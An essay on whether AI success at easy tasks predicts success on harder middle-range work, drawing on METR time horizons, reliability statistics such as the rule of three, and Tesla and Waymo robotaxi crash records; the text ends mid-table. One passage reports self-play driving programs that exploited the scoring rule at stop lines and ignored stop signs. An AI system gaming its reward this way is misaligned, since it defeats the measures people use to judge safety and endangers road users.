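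A task tolerates error if a failed attempt does little harm, so the machine can try again. Five independent attempts with a 50% chance each produce at least one success about 97% of the time, which is useful if something can pick out a successful attempt. A program searching for a proof can discard a thousand bad attempts, but a robot that drops and breaks a glass can't undo the damage. Retrying also helps less when the system fails the same task every time, as GPT-5 did on about a third of METR's tasks near its time horizon.

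A human who corrects an agent's mistakes keeps them from spoiling later steps. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt expects that giving an agent 15 minutes of tips every day or so would help a lot on a long project. Agents often make mistakes that are obvious even to someone who barely knows the project, though he finds agents only moderately good at using advice.

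These features don't rise and fall together. The three-week billing project is between the two easy ends in length, but it is harder to check than tasks at either end. A computer can check the answers at both ends, but no program can fully check whether the accounting staff will find the new billing screens usable.

Any such list is provisional. Erdil reproduces a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* table of what AI could and couldn't do, which omits programming, mathematics and question answering. He argues that forecasters who extrapolate from what AI can already do tend to underestimate its progress on tasks it can't yet do. A task that lacks all six features today may still become easy after a change in method.

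### Easily checked software and everything else

Greenblatt gives the most weight to how easily a task can be checked. Among software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify, he singles out those that need few new ideas. As of March 2026, he estimated that the best public models had a 50% time horizon of between one month and several years on these tasks. That was about 20 times as long as their horizon on METR's suite, whereas he had expected it to be about 4 times as long. He estimated that their horizon on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies was a third to a half of their horizon on METR's suite. Together, these estimates imply that the same models' horizon is 40 to 60 times as long on the easily verified tasks that need few new ideas as on the internal tasks.

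According to Greenblatt, checking helps both when companies train the model and when the agent works on a task. An agent can write a set of tests, run them, fix what fails and repeat, so a bad early decision usually does no lasting damage. Some tasks can be checked in training but not by the agent as it works. Greenblatt thinks these are much closer in difficulty to tasks that are hard for anyone to check than to tasks an agent can check itself. If he is right, most of the advantage comes from the agent checking its own work.

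His evidence includes his own trials, in which he set agents to work on two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years each. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was low quality. On a difficult AI research task that depended on choosing good ideas, they made a few days' to a little over a week's progress. These are one researcher's estimates, and outsiders can't check them because he doesn't identify the projects. He also expected reliability to remain a problem on easily checked tasks that need few new ideas. For the end of 2026, he forecast a horizon of years to decades at 50% reliability, but only hours or days at 90%.

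### Looking for the features in METR's tasks

If these features matter, they should help explain which of METR's tasks agents fail. A 2026 analysis of METR's data looked for such a pattern and found very little. The analyst placed GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, inside each task's environment and had it score the task on about 25 factors, most of them yes-or-no. The factors included whether an agent could easily check its own score, whether the task resembled common training material, and whether known approaches were enough to solve it.

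The analyst then compared these scores with how much harder each task was for AI than its length suggested:

extra difficulty = success rate predicted from human completion time − actual success rate

This figure was an average over four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Before running the full analysis, the analyst picked three factors as the most promising. Their effects were small and uncertain, and one was the opposite of what was expected. Among the other factors, only whether known approaches were sufficient had a statistically significant effect, and it was barely significant on just one of three measures.

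The scoring may partly explain this. GPT-5.4 scored each task using only what an agent would see, without the reference solutions that might have shown how much original thinking the task needed. Some definitions were vague, and the analyst checked only a limited number of scores by hand. The scores were also yes-or-no, so they didn't capture differences of degree.

The choice of tasks is probably a bigger problem. All were software tasks that a computer could grade, so they varied little in some of the features that were supposed to matter. Height is a poor predictor of success among professional basketball players for much the same reason. The result therefore doesn't contradict Greenblatt, who was comparing METR's tasks with tasks outside its suite. It does suggest that a few simple, measurable features won't explain everything, as the analyst also concluded.

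Human completion time has a similar weakness as a measure of difficulty. It would be sufficient only if nothing else helped predict whether a model would succeed at tasks that take an expert equally long. Some forecasters doubt this because a two-hour task with clear instructions may be much easier for a model than a two-hour task that starts with working out what the client wants. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of clear two-hour tasks and 30% of unclear ones. It will score 75% on a test in which 90% of the tasks are clear, but only 50% in a job where 40% are clear, even though every task takes an expert two hours.

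These forecasters propose tracking several attributes together, including the combined cost of the human and AI labor a task needs. Cost is also an imperfect measure, because the price of AI labor keeps falling. The price of a job isn't a reliable substitute either. In SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of real freelance programming jobs, the amount clients paid was only weakly related to how hard the jobs were for models.

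### Failures on easy items

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could be trusted to answer any range of easy questions. They gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families sums, anagrams, geography and science questions, and exercises in reformatting information. They rated each item's difficulty from 0 to 100 by how often people expected an average person to fail it.

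Within almost every kind of task, the models made more errors on the items people considered harder. This counts against the strong form of Moravec's paradox, in which what is hard for people is easy for machines and vice versa. But the models still made errors on the easiest items, and no LLaMA model got even 60% of them right. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items. Except for GPT-4 on the easier science questions, the models had almost no range of difficulty in which errors were unlikely.

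Human checkers reliably caught the models' errors only on easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, where an answer is simple to verify. With the models of that time, a user could not safely assume that an easy question would get a correct answer, or that a person would notice a wrong one. The study covered models released up to 2023 and excluded those that used external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques.

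Later models still had gaps of this kind. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 visual items, some of which require counting separate regions or tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5% despite its strength in reasoning and coding. The few items that one model got right were often ones that another got wrong.

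Such gaps can close quickly. In 2023, people scored 92% on GAIA, a set of questions conceptually simple for humans, while GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites GAIA as a case where the human advantage has since shrunk.

### Training on easy and hard items

The inference to the middle would be safer if whatever a model learned from easy or hard items carried over to the items between them. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested this using *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. It estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every test-taker together, in this case from the results of thousands of language models:

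P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty. Kordi and colleagues sorted the questions in each of six benchmarks into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and when the difference was large enough, some models did worse than before training. In one benchmark, models trained on the easiest group did well on neighboring groups, but their performance fell quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range upward.

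Other studies found different results. Hase and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on easy data worked almost as well on hard questions as training on hard data. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on the hardest two of five levels could also solve simple problems, while models trained on easy problems didn't improve on hard ones. The training method may explain part of the disagreement, because Kordi and colleagues trained models to imitate given answers, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a model's own successful attempts. Kordi and colleagues' largest model was also fairly small, at 14 billion parameters. They trained on only one group at a time, so they didn't test what happens when a model learns from both ends at once, which would most closely match the inference.

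Their difficulty scores show that a workable scale can exist. Newer models, whose results weren't used to calculate the scores, became steadily less accurate from the easiest group of questions to the hardest. But the scores are based on thousands of models' answers to each question, so they can't rank tasks that no model has attempted. Human measures of difficulty were a poor substitute. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 in one mathematics benchmark and −0.08 in another. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues had found a closer match between human difficulty and difficulty for models, perhaps because their items varied more, with sums of numbers from one to a hundred digits long.

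Another approach is to rate tasks on many scales. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated 16,108 test items on 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, several areas of knowledge, and how unusual the item is. In their simplified example, a model has ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. The model's abilities add up to 9 and the task's demands to only 5, but the model should still fail because the task requires a level of 4 on the second scale and the model has a level of 2.

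Across 15 language models, predictions based on these ratings beat the alternatives tested, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. Forecasts about unfamiliar tasks can therefore be well founded, but someone has to examine what the new task demands. A high score on tasks at either end of the distribution can't replace that examination.

### How tasks get into tests

Most evidence about what AI can do comes from tests, and test designers don't choose tasks at random. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, an essay from late 2024, observes that people evaluate AI on passing the bar exam and not on practicing law. Exam questions need little outside context and have clear right answers, which makes them easy to grade and easy to train on. Tests are therefore more likely to include tasks that models are likely to do well on.

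The essay's example is a robot that wins Olympic gold in downhill skiing, then in gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It has never faced an opponent or worked with a teammate, so four gold medals, or even forty in similar sports, would be little evidence of how well it would do at tennis.

A reader of the essay objected that some of its examples of things AI couldn't do, such as reminiscing with an old friend, were really about missing information. A model with access to years of messages and photographs might do quite well. The objection is reasonable, and it shows that a task's absence from tests doesn't prove models would fail it. Some researchers also select in the opposite direction, choosing tasks that expose weaknesses, such as the trivial versions of famous puzzles. Test results can therefore make AI look better or worse than it would on ordinary work. A company that wants to know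 whether an agent can maintain its billing software would learn more from a random sample of its own past requests, including those no program can grade.

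## Rare cases and the evidence needed to rule them out

A high overall success rate can hide frequent failure in the middle of a task distribution. Suppose parking lots and highways each make up 45% of a car's tasks, and it succeeds at 99.9% of them. City streets make up the other 10%, and there it succeeds at 80%. Its overall success rate is:

0.45 × 99.9% + 0.45 × 99.9% + 0.10 × 80% ≈ 97.9%

In 100,000 tasks, the car fails 90 times at the two ends and 2,000 times in the middle, so about 96% of its failures come from a tenth of its tasks. Making it perfect at both ends would raise its overall success rate only from 97.9% to 98.0%.

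Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, split a model's accuracy into one part for situations with enough training examples and another for situations without. They warn that a model can look accurate on a standard test and still be unreliable across much of its actual work. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, also found uneven performance in crash records. Automated vehicles were generally less likely than human drivers to have an accident in similar circumstances, but more likely at dawn or dusk and when turning.

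### What a clean record shows

A tester will soon notice a car that fails one city task in five. If it fails one task in a million, the tester may never see a failure, and then has to decide what the clean record proves. Let p be the chance of failure in one trial. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies:

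(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which says that after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If an LLM agent completes 150 attempts without a failure, the bound is 2%, which is just enough for the tasks that METR thought needed 98% success, though the true failure rate may be far lower.

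Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Driverless cars would have to cover 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

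Even a very safe car could fail this test by bad luck. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. If it is twice as safe, the chance is 22%, and if it is ten times as safe, 74%. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the miles needed when some failures occur:

| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
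|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row gives the distance a car that really is 20% safer must drive for the test to have an 80% chance of showing it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before releasing them. At the time, Google's whole fleet had 55 cars. Fleets have since grown a great deal, and Waymo (2026), the driverless-taxi company that began as Google's project, reported nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. But those miles came largely from carrying the public, so they don't solve the problem of proving a car safe before its release.

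### The assumptions behind the rule

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but cars that run the same software share its faults. If a hundred of them pass the same oddly marked lane closure in one afternoon, the evidence is closer to that from one trial than from a hundred.

The rule also assumes that the system doesn't change during the test. Developers update their software often, and strictly speaking, each update restarts the count. Engineers can reasonably argue that most of the old evidence still applies after a small update, but their confidence then depends partly on knowing the code, not only on the miles driven.

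For the middle, the most important assumption is that future driving will have the same mix of roads as the test. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites human crash rates ranging from one police-reported crash per 800,000 km across the United States to one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. The two figures may not count the same kinds of crash, but a 32-fold difference is too large to ignore. A car that beats the national average on highways could still crash more often in San Francisco than human drivers there do.

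A mixed test also gives a looser bound for each part of the distribution than for the whole. Suppose a car covers 275 million miles without a death, and a tenth of them are on city streets. The bound for all its driving is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For city streets alone, it is 3 divided by 27.5 million, or about 10.9 deaths per 100 million miles. If none of the miles were on city streets, the rule would give no bound for city driving.

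### Estimating how much remains unseen

A test record also contains some information about the kinds of case it has missed. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a way to use it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The *Good-Turing estimate* is:

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

Suppose engineers log 2,000 unusual events from a fleet and sort them into kinds, such as a mattress in the lane or a police officer directing traffic. If 60 kinds appear exactly once, the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is about 60 / 2,000, or 3%.

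This works because a shuffled log is equally likely to end with any of its entries. The last entry is new only if its kind appears nowhere else in the log, which is true of 60 of the 2,000 entries. The next event should be new about as often, provided it comes from the same distribution.

The estimate can be rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the error is at most 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / N), where N is the number of observations. For 2,000 events, that is about 11 percentage points, so the true value could be anywhere from zero to about 14%. The error is usually much smaller, because the guarantee must hold for every possible distribution.

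A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as a kind of case. Pal and colleagues sorted recordings from wearable motion sensors into 14 activities. When they also separated the recordings by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, the 14 kinds became 78, and more of them had few examples. With a still finer division, about 95% of the expected use fell into kinds with fewer than five examples. That figure depends as much on how finely they divided the data as on how dangerous the device is to use.

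In driving, many kinds of rare cases are combinations of conditions. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) gives the example of driving at 100 km/h or more around a tight bend in heavy rain while a vehicle ahead brakes. A car may have often encountered each of these four conditions but never all of them together.

Miles driven at an easy end don't show which kinds of case occur elsewhere, because the Good-Turing estimate applies only to the distribution that produced the log. Suppose a school crossing guard steps into the road once in every 10,000 city miles and never on a highway. By the rule of three, a car has a 95% chance of meeting at least one in 30,000 city miles, but it won't meet any in ten million highway miles. By then the highway log may contain almost no kinds of case seen only once, and the engineers could correctly conclude that the car will meet few new kinds on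 highways, but they would have learned nothing about crossing guards.

### Why rare cases are hard to learn

Once a rare case has turned up, a program still has to learn from it, and two earlier theories explain why this is difficult. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) models data as a mixture of many groups, such as photographs of one species of bird from one angle. If the group sizes have a long tail, many groups contribute a single example to the training data. Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 groups, with the second most common half as frequent as the first, the third one-third as frequent as the first, and so on. After 50,000 observations, about 17% of the observations are the only ones from their group. By the Good-Turing estimate, roughly one new case in six would then come from a group the program has never seen.

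Feldman counts an example as memorized if a program gets it right after training on it but probably wouldn't have otherwise. Memorizing the only example from a group helps if the group will come up again, and is nearly useless if the group is too rare to. It's impossible to tell which is true from a single example, so the most accurate program has to memorize both kinds. In the illustration, the best possible program has an error rate of about 15%, and a program that doesn't fit these lone examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

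The theory suggests that a car trained on highways will do badly with groups of cases that occur only in cities. But the theory assumes that, for many groups, a program can't work out the right answer from the other groups. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that experiments with images and text support Feldman's account, but that it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples can also help with new combinations. If so, a car that has learned about heavy rain and tight bends separately may need fewer examples of the two together.

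Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the rarity of safety-critical events makes training difficult. Training improves a neural network by using batches of examples to estimate which small changes to its internal numbers would raise its score. For safety, nearly all the useful information is in crashes and near misses. If one example in a million is useful, a batch of 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of containing none, and the occasional batch with one pulls the estimate sharply in one direction.

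Their theorem compares the usual estimate with one that uses only the safety-critical examples. Let ρ be the share of examples that are critical. If the other examples contribute nothing on average, and the size of the contributions doesn't depend on whether an example is critical, then:

variance of the usual estimate ≥ (1 / ρ) × variance of the estimate from critical examples

With ρ at one in a million, the variance of the usual estimate is at least a million times as large. Liu and Feng call this exponential growth, but they measure rarity by the number of zeros in 1/ρ. Making an event ten times rarer multiplies the variance by ten. They note that the assumption about the size of the contributions is most plausible early in training. Their account also implies that progress gets harder as the car improves, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous events to learn from.

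### What simulation has changed

Liu and Feng's first remedy was to train on rare events alone, which required a supply of them. Developers can now generate simulated ones. Waymo's World Model, announced in February 2026, produces artificial camera images and lidar readings (distances measured by laser) of driving scenes. Waymo's engineers can request a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, an elephant or a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur. The system builds on a model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos, so it can depict situations that Waymo's cars have never recorded.

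This removes much of the difficulty for rare cases that engineers can name. They can produce a thousand examples of a truck blocking the road the wrong way round instead of waiting for one to appear. Older simulators that reconstruct real recordings are less flexible because, according to the chip maker NVIDIA, they remain constrained by what the cameras originally captured. NVIDIA still calls safe evaluation in long-tail scenarios a critical bottleneck.

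Simulation has weaknesses of its own. In *self-play*, copies of a driving program learn by driving among one another in a simulator. *SPACeR* (2025) credits GIGAFlow, an earlier project, with producing robust driving this way, but warns that such programs can behave unpredictably around people. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes programs trained by self-play that researchers hoped to deploy in Tartu, Estonia. The programs crossed intersections without collisions in specially constructed scenarios, but they also disregarded stop signs and exploited the scoring rule at traffic-light stop lines. They relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, which copies of the same program may well do more readily than human drivers in Tartu.

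Engineers also can't learn from generated scenes how often a case occurs on real roads. If a car passes a million simulated elephants safely, the rule of three bounds its failure rate with simulated elephants. To bound the rate on real streets, developers need a simulator that reproduces how other road users behave and how often each kind of case occurs, and they can check whether it does only by comparing it with real streets.

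### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, has proposed a rule for how much work reliability takes. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described it as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, 99% is the second, 99.9% the third, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". Each nine is a tenfold cut in failures, so the claim amounts to:

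total effort = constant × log₁₀(1 / failure rate)

If each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, going from 90% to 99.999% would take four times as much work as reaching 90% did. Karpathy had a perfect ride in an early Waymo around 2014 and thought the technology was very close to ready.

His evidence that each nine takes the same effort is weak. He estimated that Tesla went through "maybe three nines or two nines" in about five years and added that he didn't know the number. That would be 20 to 30 months per nine, but he didn't say which failures he was counting, and an average over two or three nines can't show that each took equally long.

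Liu and Feng (2022) say in their preprint that the cost of handling dangerous events increases significantly as the events become rarer. One possible reason is that rarer events take more driving to collect. If engineers need 30 examples of a failure to fix it, they need 30,000 miles of driving when it happens every 1,000 miles, and 300,000 miles when it happens every 10,000. Each additional nine of reliability would then take ten times as much driving as the one before.

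Each nine could still take the same time if the fleet grew tenfold between nines, or if simulation supplied the examples. *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, a skeptical essay, quotes Waymo engineer Vincent Vanhoucke as saying events a driver meets once in a lifetime happen to Waymo's fleet every week or month. Karpathy may therefore have described a growing company's pace correctly even if the work per nine was not constant.

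Some measurements from simulation allow a partial test. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), researchers trained driving programs by self-play on different numbers of maps and then tested them in simulated traffic:

| Training maps | At-fault collision rate | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% | |
| 100 | 28.9% | 1.5 times |
| 1,000 | 5.8% | 5 times |
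| 10,000 | 3.2% | 1.8 times |
| 50,000 | 3.8% | None |

The first thousandfold increase in maps cut at-fault collisions about 13-fold, a little more than one nine, and the gains were very uneven. The last increase didn't measurably reduce at-fault collisions, although collisions of all kinds fell from 9.0% to 7.6%. Adding a different kind of data could take much less effort. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving data cut the at-fault rate from 28.9% to 16.8%. Maps are only one part of the effort, and these programs were far less reliable than a commercial robotaxi, so we can't tell from these results how much effort a fifth nine takes. But they are a reason to expect that the effort needed for each nine depends on the method and varies from one nine to the next.

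Patel suggested that further nines of reliability might now take less effort, because current language and vision models already have the common sense to understand someone waving a car down the road. Karpathy wasn't sure how much the models provide without extra work and said they still had many gaps, but neither he nor Patel offered a measurement.

Constant effort is best treated as a rule of thumb, but even if it holds, the nines have to be added where most of the failures occur. The car in the opening example has three nines at each end and less than two overall. To reach 99.9% overall with the ends unchanged, its failure rate on city streets has to fall from 20% to 0.1%, a 200-fold cut, or 2.3 nines. Even if the car never failed at the ends, that rate would still have to fall to 1%, a 20-fold cut, or 1.3 nines.

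### Stopping, asking for help and undoing mistakes

The main reply to this argument is that a machine doesn't need to solve every rare case. It can detect a problem and then stop, call a person for help or undo what it has done. In the opening example, the car fails 2,090 times in 100,000 tasks. If it detected 95% of those failures in advance and stopped safely each time, only about 105 would do harm, a twentyfold reduction without any improvement in its ability to drive.

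A Waymo car that can't tell which lane to take can stop and contact a remote worker, who picks the lane or draws a path. *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem* treats this as proof that the cars aren't fully autonomous, but concedes that they very rarely crash before asking for help and apparently know when to ask. To a passenger who wants to get home safely, this matters more than whether the cars count as fully autonomous. Karpathy objects that Waymo has moved the person out of sight without removing them, though he said he didn't know the details of its system. If each car asks for help equally often, a fleet ten times as large needs about ten times as many helpers.

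The approach depends on recognizing trouble, which is itself a rare-event problem. Suppose a car meets real danger in one moment out of a million, and its detector gives a false alarm in one safe moment out of 10,000. The detector will then give about 100 false alarms for every real danger. A less sensitive detector would give fewer false alarms but miss more dangers. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that existing methods tend to be either too cautious or prone to overlooking dangerous events. It proposes training the detector in stages, with a larger share of dangerous events at each stage.

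Highways were one of the easy ends in Musk's argument, but they have rare cases too. In November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while a crew cleared debris, and a driverless Waymo didn't recognize that it should wait. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the car approached the stopped traffic, looked for a way around it and edged toward a gap beside the patrol cars. It rejoined the line after officers closed the gap. Two weeks later, Waymo recalled its robotaxis over closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic, as Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

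A driverless vehicle also needs a safe way to stop. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that such a vehicle has to enforce its own operating limits, for instance by recognizing conditions it wasn't designed for. It may already be in the middle of a junction or in front of a fire engine when it recognizes them. If it then blocks an ambulance without hitting anything, the incident may not appear in crash statistics. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, describes a CNN investigation that found disruptions to emergency responses, alongside company data showing far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have.

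A stop that is harmless when one car makes it can cause harm when many cars make it at once. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026. Whatever drains one car's battery, such as a long traffic jam, is likely to affect nearby cars too, so a company that plans for one stranded car at a time will have too few people to move them.

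Mistakes are easiest to undo in software. An agent that damages a program can restore yesterday's version if it or someone else notices before later work builds on the damage. It can't take back a payment that the recipient has already spent, or a confidential file that a stranger has read. A company can let the agent work freely on a copy and have a person approve any step the agent can't reverse.

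Stopping also works better in some parts of the task distribution than in others. At walking pace in a parking lot, a car that meets a situation it can't handle can usually stop within a few feet and inconvenience one or two people. On a highway, a stationary car is a hazard, so the car needs to reach the shoulder. On a city street, the right place to stop may depend on a tram line, a cyclist or a siren two blocks away. A good record of stopping in parking lots and on highways is therefore weak evidence about stopping on city streets, and a company that relies on stopping as a safeguard has to test it there.

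## What happened to the driving forecast

When Musk talked about filling the gap in 2019, he expected a limited group of owners to get supervised city driving by the end of that year, a little over two months later. Tesla released it to selected owners in October 2020, twelve months after the remark, as a test version called Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta. In November 2022, just over three years after the forecast, Tesla opened the software to everyone in North America who had bought the option.

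Whether the 2020 version was "feature-complete" depends on which of Musk's two definitions one uses. The weaker definition required only "some chance" of getting from home to work without an intervention, and the 2020 version could sometimes do that. But early users took over too often for a trip without interventions to be likely.

By 2025 the car had probably met the stricter definition too. Fortune (2025) reported crowd-sourced data showing that drivers using a version released that May made a critical disengagement about every 340 miles of mixed city and highway driving. If these takeovers came at random, about 94% of twenty-mile commutes would have had none. The share with no intervention at all was lower, since drivers also take over for minor reasons. The volunteers who logged their trips may also not have been typical. Even so, "most likely without interventions" had become a reasonable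 description of a commute.

The same rate would be unacceptable in a driverless car, because a person who travels 12,000 miles a year would need about 35 critical disengagements and there would be no driver to make them.

The way Tesla closed the gap also matters for the fourth premise, that a single ability produces the success at both ends and works in the middle. For years its cars ran one program on highways and another on city streets. In version 11, which most users received in 2023, Tesla replaced the old highway program with the newer city software, so one program covered the whole range of speeds. But it wasn't the program that had made highways easy in 2019. The cars, cameras and fleet data carried over from the ends to the middle, while much of the driving software carried over from the middle to the ends.

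### Tesla without a driver

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. It started with 10 to 12 cars and supervised rides, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Tesla removed the safety monitors on January 22, 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* in Motorhead (2026), a newsletter written by a critic of the company. That was more than five years after the first Tesla owners got supervised city driving.

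Driverless mileage grew slowly at first and then very fast. In July 2026 Tesla reported 380,000 miles in six cities (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Six weeks later it announced a total of one million (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). On December 2 it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari noted that the company hadn't made clear whether that figure included supervised miles.

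Driverless miles alone could account for most of that total. Motorhead puts them at nearly 2 million through September, which leaves about 8 million for the next nine weeks, or 0.9 million a week. Lambert (2026) reported in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that in mid-October the fleet's best driverless week was 558,000 miles. By early December it was covering about 230,000 miles a day, or 1.6 million a week, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A steady climb between those two rates would produce roughly the remaining 8 million.

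All these mileages come from Tesla, but companies must also report crashes involving automated driving to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In July, Tesla told investors that its driverless cars had "zero notable incidents". Motorhead's tally of the NHTSA reports shows three driverless crashes a month from May to July, then nine in August and six in September. Both can be true if none of the early crashes was "notable", but outsiders can't easily judge that. According to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026), Tesla had redacted every crash narrative in the database as confidential business information as of February 2026, while Waymo and three other companies described theirs in detail.

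The 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles come to about one per 83,000 miles. EVXL had earlier found one per 57,000 miles, mostly with monitors aboard, and compared this with a human rate of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. That comparison is unfair to Tesla, because robotaxi companies must report any contact that causes damage, while people don't report an estimated 60% of property-damage crashes to the police. Some of Tesla's crashes were also very slow. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel, had four crashes on driverless taxi duty in its first two months, all at about 5 mph or less.

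Injuries are a better basis for comparison. Motorhead mentions one driverless injury crash through September, in which someone needed hospital treatment. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about six injury crashes over the same distance on the Austin streets that Waymo uses. That is encouraging for Tesla and doesn't fit Motorhead's headline, which calls the robotaxis less safe than humans. But one crash is very little evidence, and Tesla's cars may drive on easier streets.

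Tesla's safety figures for supervised cars can't supply the missing evidence. They measure the software and a watchful driver together, and according to Motorhead, 58% of the miles in Tesla's October 2026 report were still on highways. Tesla warns that the national average it uses for comparison may be too high or too low because it and the government collect data differently.

In September 2026 the robotaxis still appeared to avoid highways, one of the two easy ends in Musk's argument. *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026) describes a passenger in north Austin who booked a trip that normally takes about ten minutes by highway. The car went far to the south on surface streets. Other riders said it doesn't use the city's highways and avoids level railroad crossings, so it had to find a bridge over the tracks. Their explanation is secondhand, but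 Lambert also treats the highway limit as a known feature of the service.

### City streets first at Waymo

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 and to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. In both places it kept passengers off freeways. Waymo reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. It calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

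To calculate the human crash rate for this comparison, researchers start with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, leave out freeways, and divide by the miles people drive on the remaining roads. They then weight the parts of each city where Waymo drives most more heavily, because a mile downtown is riskier than a mile in a quiet suburb. For crashes with any injury, they also raise the human rate to account for the estimated 32% that go unreported. They don't adjust the rate for serious injuries, which if anything makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

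The human benchmark is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, which would mean 57 to 58 crashes over Waymo's total distance. Waymo's cars had about three, including crashes that weren't their fault. Chance can't explain a difference this large. But with so few crashes, the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%, even if the benchmark is exactly right.

This is Waymo's analysis of its own record, though it relies on reports that Waymo must file with NHTSA, and Waymo publishes their identification numbers so that others can repeat the work. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raises a different concern in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles belong to versions no longer in use. If the newer versions are better, the average understates current safety,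 but after one bad update it could overstate current safety for months before the change showed up in the total.

The breakdown by type of crash bears directly on Musk's argument. Waymo has some of its largest advantages at junctions and around pedestrians and cyclists, where city streets differ most from highways and parking lots:

| Crashes with any injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
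|---|---|---|
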